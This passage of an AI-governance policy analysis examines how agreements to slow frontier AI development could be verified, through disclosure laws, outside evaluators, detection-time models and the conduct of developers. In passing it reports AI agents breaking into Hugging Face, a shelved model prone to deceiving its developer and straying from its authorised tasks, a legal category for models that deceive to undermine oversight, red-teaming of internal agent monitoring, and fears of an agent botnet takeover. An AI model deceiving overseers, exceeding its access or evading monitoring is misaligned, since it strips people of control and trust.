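The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases its deadlines for inspectors on how quickly a state could make a bomb. Its safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as enough nuclear material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, that the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. It also gives estimates of the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn that material into finished metal parts for a weapon.

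| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of the same materials | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The more quickly a state could use the material, the sooner inspectors must notice that it is missing. But every detection goal is at least as long as the conversion time, so inspectors could meet the goal and still be too late for anyone to intervene. An AI agreement meant to allow a response should set the deadline at the breakout time minus the time needed to confirm a finding and act on it.

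Gan's catch-up times can stand in for the conversion time. A follower that begins to cheat in month 12 needs 8.6 months to overtake the leader. If the leader needs one month to confirm the evidence and two to restart, inspectors have 5.6 months to find the breach. If each visit has a 50% chance of exposing it, inspectors would find it 87.5% of the time in three visits and 94% of the time in four, so to be at least 90% sure of finding it, they would need four visits, or about one every six weeks. If the cheating begins in month 24, the catch-up time is 5.7 months, which leaves 2.7 months for detection, and inspectors would have to visit about every three weeks.

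The standard for deterrence is looser. If inspectors came at random times, four times a year on average, each visit would need only a 10% chance of finding a breach to provide the monitoring intensity *m* that deters cheating at the start of Gan's pause. To limit successful breakouts to 10%, each visit would need a 58% chance. Findings from independent methods add together, so if satellites yielded 0.02 findings a month and whistleblowers yielded 0.03, *m* would be 0.05. In practice, the methods may fail together, and a site hidden well enough to escape one visit may escape the next for the same reason. The true *m* would then be lower than calculated.

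For a firm or country deciding whether to stop, the relevant measure is ω, how quickly it learns that a rival has stopped. Power meters and cameras could quickly show that a declared data centre had shut down, so the lag will probably depend on how long it takes to search for undeclared ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building a partial system early, with the legal authority and precedents to fill its gaps quickly if governments later want an agreement. Much of the search could then be finished before anyone had to prove they had stopped.

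Monitoring declared training could shorten the deployment lag, *L*, because rivals would learn of a large run while it was under way instead of when the developer released the model. They would still need to find out what the model could do. Scher and Thiergart think researchers have nearly solved, in theory, the problem of proving that an evaluator is testing the real model, at least for basic tests. But existing chips may not be secure enough to support such proofs between rival states, and the tests can miss dangerous abilities. If the developer then improved the model without a large run, rivals might not learn of the improvement until the developer released it.

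These methods have no measured detection times to use in the three games. Koopmanschap and Barten give none for the eight proposals, and "near real time" describes how often a location check can report, not how long it took to expose an actual diversion. Ratings such as "high effectiveness" cannot be converted into values of ω, *L* or *m*. Researchers could begin to measure these values by staging breaches in which one team conceals a training run and another tries to find it. Baker and colleagues list pilot programmes and adversarial testing among the work still to be done.

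## How much of this do present laws, company practice and talks supply?

To rely on an agreement, each party would need to know how much compute its rivals have, which training runs are under way and what the unreleased models can do. It would also need independent confirmation of this information in time to respond. At the end of 2026, some US states and the European Union require developers to disclose some of this information, and a few developers voluntarily show outsiders more. Nearly all the confidential information goes to regulators or to evaluators the developers chose, and foreign rivals have no right to see it.

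### What must developers disclose by law?

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at about the same time. California and New York place the heaviest duties on developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

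The amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, requires little disclosure about the pace of AI development. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish the release date, the intended uses, any restrictions and summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. It does not have to say how much compute it used. Every two years it must also give the state its addresses, contacts and main owners. The office that administers the act can ask for more in that filing, so New York might be able to request data on chips without a new law.

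New York's act does not require developers to announce training runs. It also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. The strictest limit proposed for an international agreement is 10^24 operations, so a run could exceed that limit almost a hundredfold and the act would still not cover the resulting model.

California, New York and Illinois all require some disclosure about internal use of models. California legislators removed risk assessments of internal models from SB 53's public disclosure requirements, according to a California Legislature analysis. Large developers instead send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another agreed schedule. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts the summaries from public records requests. New York also keeps the summaries it receives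 confidential, though its office may share them with other government bodies. Illinois requires summaries on a similar schedule, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

If a developer began using a much stronger model at a random point in the quarter, the next summary would be due about six weeks later on average. Anthropic took about as long, 42 days, to publish its report on Claude Mythos Preview after first using the model internally. Rivals could read that report, but only officials see the summaries. The summaries also describe risks, so a developer that judged a new model safe might say little about how capable it was.

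The EU comes closest to requiring notice of a training run. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 operations in training. The developer must also record the compute used and show the record to the Commission's AI Office on request.

Developers can demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice from July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office a risk report on each of their most capable models around the time of release, and usually have outside evaluators test the model. But these duties mainly concern models that developers put on the EU market, so they might never apply to a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company had no plans to release.

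### Why is an incident report not notice of a breach?

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, or 24 if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The EU code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. These periods are far shorter than the response windows in Gan's game, but they begin when a developer learns of an incident, and a developer that resumes training may have no incident to report.

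New York's act defines four kinds of incident. The first three are unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to undermine oversight, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A theft of weights that hurt nobody would not meet the first definition, even though it could quickly erase a leader's advantage.

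The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents can't be used to estimate ω, the rate at which rivals learn of each other's conduct. A developer that secretly resumed training in March, during a pause, and finished in July without an accident would have broken the agreement for four months with no incident to report. Another developer might keep the pause and still have to report an accident with an older model.

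Incident reports could still help an agreement indirectly. In Fudenberg and Koh's games, the disaster ends everyone's profits, so a report of it would come too late. But reports of smaller accidents might convince developers that the hazard is higher than they thought, and a higher hazard often makes restraint easier to sustain.

The United States and the Soviet Union had separate agreements for accidents and for planned activity. In 1971 they promised to tell each other immediately about accidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon. In 1988 they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, and each could check the other's notices with its own satellites and radar. An AI version of the 1988 agreement would require telling rivals before starting or resuming a large training run.

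### What have outside evaluators been able to see?

Some companies have shown evaluators much more than the law requires. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The same evaluator examined four competitors over the same month, as an agreement between companies might require, but all four are American.

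Companies gave evaluators different degrees of access for three later reviews. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also drew on extensive private data. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks inside OpenAI, spent mainly on estimating how much of its AI agents' activity the company monitored and how robust the monitoring was.

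| Review | What evaluators could see | Limits on what the public could see | Days from the date under review to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues, on Anthropic | The internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither | 97 |
| METR, on Anthropic | The private risk report and other non-public data | Anthropic could redact non-public information | 113 |
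| Rein and Kaufman, on OpenAI | Code, monitoring settings and documents, plus interviews with about a dozen staff | The full 61-page report was internal | 93 |

Even with the narrowest access, Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from its public report, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The private data on research speed also mattered. Anthropic's public report of August 2026 said that AI had greatly sped up the company's research, but had less than doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators.

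METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If an agreement had prohibited a doubling of research speed, a rival who read only the public report would have thought Anthropic was complying, while an evaluator with the private report would have known that its compliance was in doubt.

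A redacted review can still be useful to a rival. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. Readers could then tell a report that omitted a few trade secrets from one whose conclusions rested on evidence they could not examine. In its October assessment of Anthropic's research speed, METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the secret. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so two honest evaluators might disagree about whether a developer had crossed a limit, and a rival would have no way to judge between them.

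The OpenAI exercise shows the weakness of a single visit. It covered the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July and did not assess changes already in progress. OpenAI later said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated this, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026). Under an agreement, evaluators would have to return, or stay, to confirm that a developer had done what it promised.

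The reviews also took 93 to 113 days to reach the public. If a follower started cheating in month 24 of Gan's pause, and the leader needed three months to confirm the evidence and restart, inspectors would have about 82 days to find the breach. But the evaluators presumably reached their main findings well before publication, and an agreement could require them to report a suspected breach immediately.

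Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was receiving access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, though Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive information it cannot share publicly. An agreement would have to count these, so the evaluators would need permission to confirm the totals to other parties.

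Amodei had proposed in September that every frontier company admit evaluators in this way, calling it "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". SE Gyges (2026) quotes and rejects the proposal in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, that social ties like those it has to AI companies would disqualify a financial auditor, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

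The last objection is stronger against METR as a regulator than as a monitor of an agreement. An evaluator does not need the power to stop a training run if rivals will respond to its report. If Anthropic expelled METR, rivals could treat that as a warning. The social ties matter more, because companies in the same city might accept them but the Chinese government probably would not.

Most of this access depends on the companies' consent. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six of them signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

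Of the three states, only Illinois will require independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York only ask developers to describe how they use outside assessors, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a "self-described policy commitment". In Illinois, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the act's requirements for its safety framework, so a developer could pass every audit while developing AI as fast as it can.

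Employees could reveal what auditors miss. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, and covered employees may also use a state hotline. Davis Wright Tremaine finds no whistleblower provisions in New York's act. California protects employees who are whistleblowers, but its legislators removed contractors from the bill. That could matter for an agreement because contractors often build and maintain data centres and may be the first to notice a hidden one.

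### What would talks and pending proposals add?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. One government could use such a channel to warn the other about an AI system that had escaped control, or to ask about a suspicious data centre. But the channel would not let either government check the other's answer. They would have to negotiate a way to check answers separately.

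On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. Independent checks could become a form of verification, but they could also mean that each country appoints evaluators for its own companies. None of the four subjects is a limit on the pace of development, so the checks might show that a developer managed its risks but not whether it had slowed down.

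Amodei's November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines US legislation that deals with pace directly. It follows the September essay that proposed embedded evaluators. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading developers, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

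That wait would limit how much a developer could gain from a hidden model, but its value to rivals depends on when they learn of the model. If the developer had to report the model within three days, rivals would have at least 57 days to respond before it could speed up further research. With only a summary every three months, they might not learn of the model until the wait was over. The proposal would bind only developers under US law, but it could still help an international agreement, because the US government cannot credibly claim that its companies have slowed down unless it can see what they are doing.

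A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would give the government less power than that. According to The Next Web's October report on the leaked draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A breach of a pacing agreement would rarely meet that test, since a developer can advance in secret without creating an imminent danger. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. If a federal law overrode the states' duties on internal use without replacing them, the government could know less about unreleased models than it does now.

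### Which requirements are met?

The table lists a requirement as partly met if only some developers are covered, or if the information goes only to a regulator or evaluator. It includes New York's and Illinois's duties as present law, although they begin in January 2027.

| What an agreement would need | What exists at the end of 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt reports of serious accidents | Deadlines of 24 hours to 15 days for reports to authorities in the three states and the EU | Met in those places |
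| Notice of large training runs | EU notice within two weeks above 10^25 operations, with no equivalent in New York's act | Partly met |
| Information on unreleased models | Confidential risk summaries every three months in the three states, and voluntary reports | Partly met |
| Independent checking | Voluntary access for evaluators such as METR, and Illinois audits from 2028 | Partly met |
| A count of each developer's chips and data centres | Records of the compute used for particular models in the EU, but no full count | Unmet |
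| Notice that a developer has resumed or sped up | Incident reports, which a smooth training run does not trigger | Unmet |
| A search for undeclared sites | National intelligence, but no agreed inspections | Unmet |
| Access for a foreign rival | A US-China channel for incidents, and a British proposal that mentions independent checks | Unmet |

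## Does the behaviour of AI developers bear the models out?

In Fudenberg and Koh's games, restraint is easier to sustain when each developer loses more from its rival's advances, all else being equal. The behaviour of AI companies seems to contradict this result, because a developer that loses ground to a rival appears more likely to rush its next release, cut testing or loosen a safety commitment than to hold back.

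Racing among AI developers would refute the result only if competitive erosion, β, had risen by itself. Competition usually raises the scaling gain, α, as well, because a developer that loses customers could win them back by building a better model. When α and β rise together, the games imply faster disclosure, which is consistent with the behaviour the objection describes. Developers may also race because they think the hazard is low, doubt that their rivals would ever stop, or cannot tell whether their rivals have stopped.

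The fact that developers race is weak evidence for the models, because joint racing is an equilibrium at every level of hazard when firms can hide their models. A proper test would need an agreement in force and a change that raised only β. For example, phone makers might start installing one company's model for free, so that each improvement in it took more users from the other developers. The result predicts that those developers could then keep the agreement with slower disclosure than before.

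### How have developers responded to their rivals?

Developers have timed releases in response to each other. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that his company would "pull up some releases". In December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, according to the Wall Street Journal and The Information. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, though its executives said the model had been in development for many months.

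No company can develop a frontier model in ten days, so the memo could have changed the release date but not the research behind the model. An early release also shortens the time a model stays hidden from rivals. In the pacing game, a shorter deployment lag makes restraint easier to sustain, so rivalry over release dates could help an agreement even though it looks like racing.

A developer that moves faster has less time for testing. On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. One tester of GPT-4 had six months, while some testers of o3 had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, while OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms choose only how fast to advance, so shorter tests are not direct evidence for or against their result. The shorter tests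 fit *Racing to the Precipice* better, because the teams in that model give up safety for a better chance of winning.

Some companies' safety policies take account of what their rivals do. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 warned that the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 15 April 2025 let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly.

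Anthropic replaced an unconditional pledge with a conditional one. In 2023 it pledged not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. TIME reported on 24 February 2026 that the company had dropped that pledge. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if it believed that it led its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

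These policies are weaker than unconditional promises, but they resemble strategies that sustain restraint in the pacing game. In one, a firm holds back until it sees its rival breach, then races. In another, the follower always races and the leader decides whether the danger justifies waiting for the follower, much as Anthropic now proposes. The conditional clauses therefore fit the models' account of what each developer will do alone. However, a clause may let a company relax its safeguards when a rival does without obliging it to tighten them when rivals do, and a series of such responses can only weaken safeguards.

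An older case is harder to reconcile with the models. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the company disbanded the team in 2024 and that, according to press reports, it never kept the promise.

The pacing game treats the speed of safety progress, *g*, as fixed. But if competition leads developers to move computing power from safety research to products, more erosion could also mean slower safety progress. With the earlier inputs, raising erosion, β, from 1 to 1.2 lengthens the longest tolerable deployment lag from 0.27 to 0.32. If *g* also falls from 0.5 to 0.45, the longest tolerable lag drops to 0.23, so a 10% fall in *g* outweighs a 20% rise in erosion. The OpenAI case gives a better reason than hurried releases do to doubt that more erosion lengthens the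 tolerable lag in practice, though it does not prove that competition slows safety progress.

Competition can also push developers toward safer practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices to attract staff and customers. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company, and it concerns safety practices rather than speed. None of the three games includes such a reward for restraint.

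### Have developers given anything up?

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the heads of four rival developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. Amodei (2026) went first, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed two and a half hours after the essay appeared. That evening Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

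Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up AI research around the summer, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Both reasons suggest that he saw a greater hazard than before, so the shift between Davos in January and the September essay is at least in the direction that Fudenberg and Koh's stopping game predicts.

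But the politics had also changed. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals Altman and Musk* reported that Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, had left the industry days earlier, accusing the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Midterm elections were 51 days away, and Berkowitz suggests that voluntary restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. None of the games includes a threat of regulation, so they cannot be used to tell how much of the shift came from fear of a disaster rather than fear of regulation.

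The endorsements also involve very little sacrifice. A developer in either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma would support a joint slowdown, and Amodei's version does not require anyone to halt training. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far the companies would go in imposing new limits.

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July 2026 with more than 1,100 signatures from staff at AI companies, and Fudenberg and Koh cite 1,386 by mid-September. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. Their request suggests that many people inside the companies think verification is missing, but it does not show that they would slow down without it.

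Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more prone to deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

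By shelving the model, OpenAI gave up the revenue it would have earned before GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. That decision counts against the view that competition always overrides safety standards. It is weaker evidence about pacing, because a deceptive model is also a poor product. Shelving a model also does not necessarily slow research on the next one, and rivals cannot see whether the developer still uses the shelved model internally.

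Altman also said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This gave up, or at least postponed, a large source of money. The decision is relevant to the discount rate, *r*, because a company under less pressure for quick returns can wait longer for the benefits of restraint. But companies delay share sales for many other reasons, so the decision is hard to interpret.

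Anthropic went further in November. It will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on improving later models during the first 14 days after training it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that the company has also delayed training.

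How much progress is lost during the wait depends on how much the new model would have helped. If it would have made research 20% faster than the previous model did, 14 days without it would mean losing about 2.8 days of progress. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. He supposes, as an optimistic case, that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of self-improvement and the level of capability he fears, in which case the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

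The wait that Amodei wants the law to impose on every leading developer is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted alone. A company might behave this way because it would hold back further if its rivals had to do the same, or because it wanted to look restrained while giving up little. Rivals could tell these motives apart if several companies accepted the longer wait and evaluators checked whether each kept to it.

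### What if some developers stay outside?

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing game has two firms, while the real race has many. Adding firms does not necessarily shorten the tolerable lag. If every rival sees a breach after the same delay and responds by racing, the formula for *L\** still holds, with β representing the combined erosion from all the rivals. But a larger group is more likely to include a developer that thinks the danger is small. If each developer had an independent 90% chance of judging the danger serious enough to pace, the chance that all of them would do so is 59% for five developers and 35% for ten.

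A developer outside the agreement is a greater problem, because it continues at full speed while the others slow down. Suppose the members are six months ahead of the outsider, measured by progress at full speed. If they pause, the outsider catches up in six months. If they continue at half speed, it catches up in 12 months, and at 80% speed in 30. Whatever speed the members choose, the outsider catches up once they have delayed their own progress by six months, the length of their lead.

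Amodei writes that the lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, limits how far companies in democracies can slow down. He also hopes that slowing down could provide "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. With a six-month lead, American companies could not gain that much time by themselves unless their slowdown also slowed Chinese developers.

That could happen if followers depend on the leader's ideas, as in Gan's baseline. Distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) could keep followers closer to the leader. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. A US official told Reuters in November that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers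 called it one factor among several.

Distillation can help a follower narrow the leader's lead, but it is a poor way to overtake, because the follower is copying a model the leader has already built. To get ahead, a follower needs its own research and a large supply of chips. Limits on distillation would therefore protect the lead that allows the leader to slow down, and limits on chips would also make it harder for a follower to pass a leader that had paused.

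Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, help outsiders in a similar way, because a new company can start from a published model instead of training its own. An agreement also cannot undo publication, so any danger from the model remains after development stops, and developers have less to gain by stopping. But rivals can test a published model from the day of its release, so open-weight developers may be easier to monitor, at least if they publish their best models.

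### What if developers disagree about the danger?

In the models, everyone agrees on the hazard, but public views of it vary widely. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel. Häggström thinks the danger requires a full stop. Amodei rejects a pause and believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

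A developer that thinks the hazard is smaller than its gain from scaling would keep racing no matter what it learned about its rivals, as the stopping game predicts. Evidence about the danger might change its mind. The Hugging Face incident seems to have had that effect on Amodei, who urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

Developers who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether more time would reduce it. One common argument for racing, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe but reject overall, is that safety researchers need more capable models to study. If so, slower development would also lower *g*, and companies pacing themselves by the state of safety research would have to slow down again. Amodei thinks this argument was good in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He now calls current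 models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", which implies that researchers already have plenty to study. The argument could regain its force after a long slowdown.

### Do investors and competition law rule out restraint?

Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, notes that other forces still push for acceleration, and Berkowitz thinks there is too much money at stake for companies to simply stop. Short horizons make restraint harder in the models, but an investor who plans to sell within a year may still care about later earnings, because the sale price depends on what buyers expect the company to earn. The pressure to accelerate is greater when a company needs to raise money soon and must show investors rapid growth to get it. Disclosure cannot relieve that pressure, but an agreement that slowed every company's spending might.

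Competition law is a more direct obstacle for companies. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. US law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products could look like one. In 1969, for example, the US Justice Department sued the large American carmakers, accusing them of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution. The companies settled without admitting guilt.

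Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing game do not need a contract, because each chooses its own speed in response to what it sees. US law generally permits competitors to act alike without an agreement. But joint racing is also an equilibrium, and companies would probably have to talk to each other to move away from it. They would also have to share information about unreleased models, which could itself raise suspicion. A government could avoid both problems by setting the pace in law and having evaluators report to it. A treaty would require such laws anyway, since each state would have to make its own companies comply.

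### Does pacing mainly protect incumbents?

David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic in September to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the call to slow down was an election-season ploy or "just another bid for regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Sacks also suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

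Some supporters of regulation also suspect that leading AI developers would use it to protect their own position. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz among critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents. In December, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, interpreted the companies' latest requests for strict limits as a confession that they did not trust themselves or each other. Political Wire replied in *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) that perhaps they just wanted to block new competitors.

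The charge rests on the same reasoning as the result on erosion. With the pacing game's usual inputs, firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing once the effective hazard exceeds 0.5. If β rose from 1 to 1.9, that cutoff would fall to 0.05, so the firms would want to slow down even if there were very little danger. If β were greater than α, a case that Fudenberg and Koh exclude, each joint advance would lower both firms' profits. They would then gain from a joint slowdown even if AI were safe, much as members of a cartel gain by limiting production. A company's support for pacing therefore does not prove that it believes the hazard is high.

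Amodei answers that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for years, and that it has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders cannot easily check that claim, but they can check some of what Anthropic has done since Sacks's dare, including letting in METR's evaluators. The two-week wait, however, is such a small burden that a company seeking only favourable rules might accept it too. VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks still called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

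Sacks's dare is also a poor test of sincerity. When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, a firm that wants a joint slowdown may still race rather than slow down first, because slowing alone gives up its position without stopping its rival.

The design of the rules is better evidence. Fixed costs, such as a licence that every developer must buy, fall hardest on small companies and protect large ones. Duties that begin only at a high level of revenue or computing power, as in California and New York, fall mostly on the incumbents. So would a requirement for leading companies to host embedded evaluators. Anthropic's leaked bill points the other way in one respect, since it would have overridden some of the state laws that bind Anthropic. An agreement could also protect new entrants by limiting only the most capable models and leaving other developers free to catch up. However, that would narrow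 the lead that members need if some developers stay outside the agreement.

### What do sales and market shares reveal?

If researchers could measure α, β and λ, they could check whether developers behave as the models predict. Sales data provide some evidence about α and β. When Anthropic announced a funding round in February 2026, it put its annualised revenue at $14 billion and said the figure had grown more than tenfold in each of the previous three years. But its rivals were also advancing during those years. When two firms advance together in Fudenberg and Koh's games, profits grow at the rate α − β, so researchers can infer at best that difference from growth. The same difference is consistent with very different disclosure limits, as these calculations with the earlier inputs show.

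| Game | α | β | α − β | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping (news of a stop) | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 25 |
| Stopping (news of a stop) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 15 |
| Stopping (news of a stop) | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 10 |
| Pacing (deployment lag) | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Pacing (deployment lag) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Pacing (deployment lag) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.16 |

Revenue is also not profit, and the market may have grown because customers were learning to use AI rather than because the models improved.

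Market shares come closer to measuring β. Similarweb, which tracks web traffic, estimates that ChatGPT's share of visits to generative AI sites fell from about 87% to about 65% during 2025, while Gemini's rose from about 6% to more than 20%. Gemini improved a great deal that year, but Google also promoted it through products people already used. Total visits were also growing, so ChatGPT could lose share without losing users.

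A better estimate would compare a developer's profits just before and just after an unexpected release by a rival. Developers often time releases to answer each other, so the researcher would have to separate the effect of the rival's model from the effect of the developer's own response. Business customers on long contracts might also take months to switch. Even a good estimate would measure only the harm from a released model, and the largest harm from a secret advance might come from a model that nobody outside its developer had seen.

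The hazard is the hardest of the three to measure, because the disaster in the models has never happened. If the hazard had been constant, the absence of a disaster in the roughly three and three-quarter years between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and December 2026 would rule out only values above about 80% a year at the usual 95% confidence level. If the hazard is rising, as Amodei believes, that record is an even weaker guide to the years ahead. Smaller incidents are more common, but nobody knows how many of them to expect for each disaster. The botnet Amodei fears could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage without ending every developer's profits, so even an accurate forecast of it would not be an estimate of λ.

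In the pacing game, even a factor-of-two error in λ could change the answer from no lag being tolerable to any lag being tolerable.
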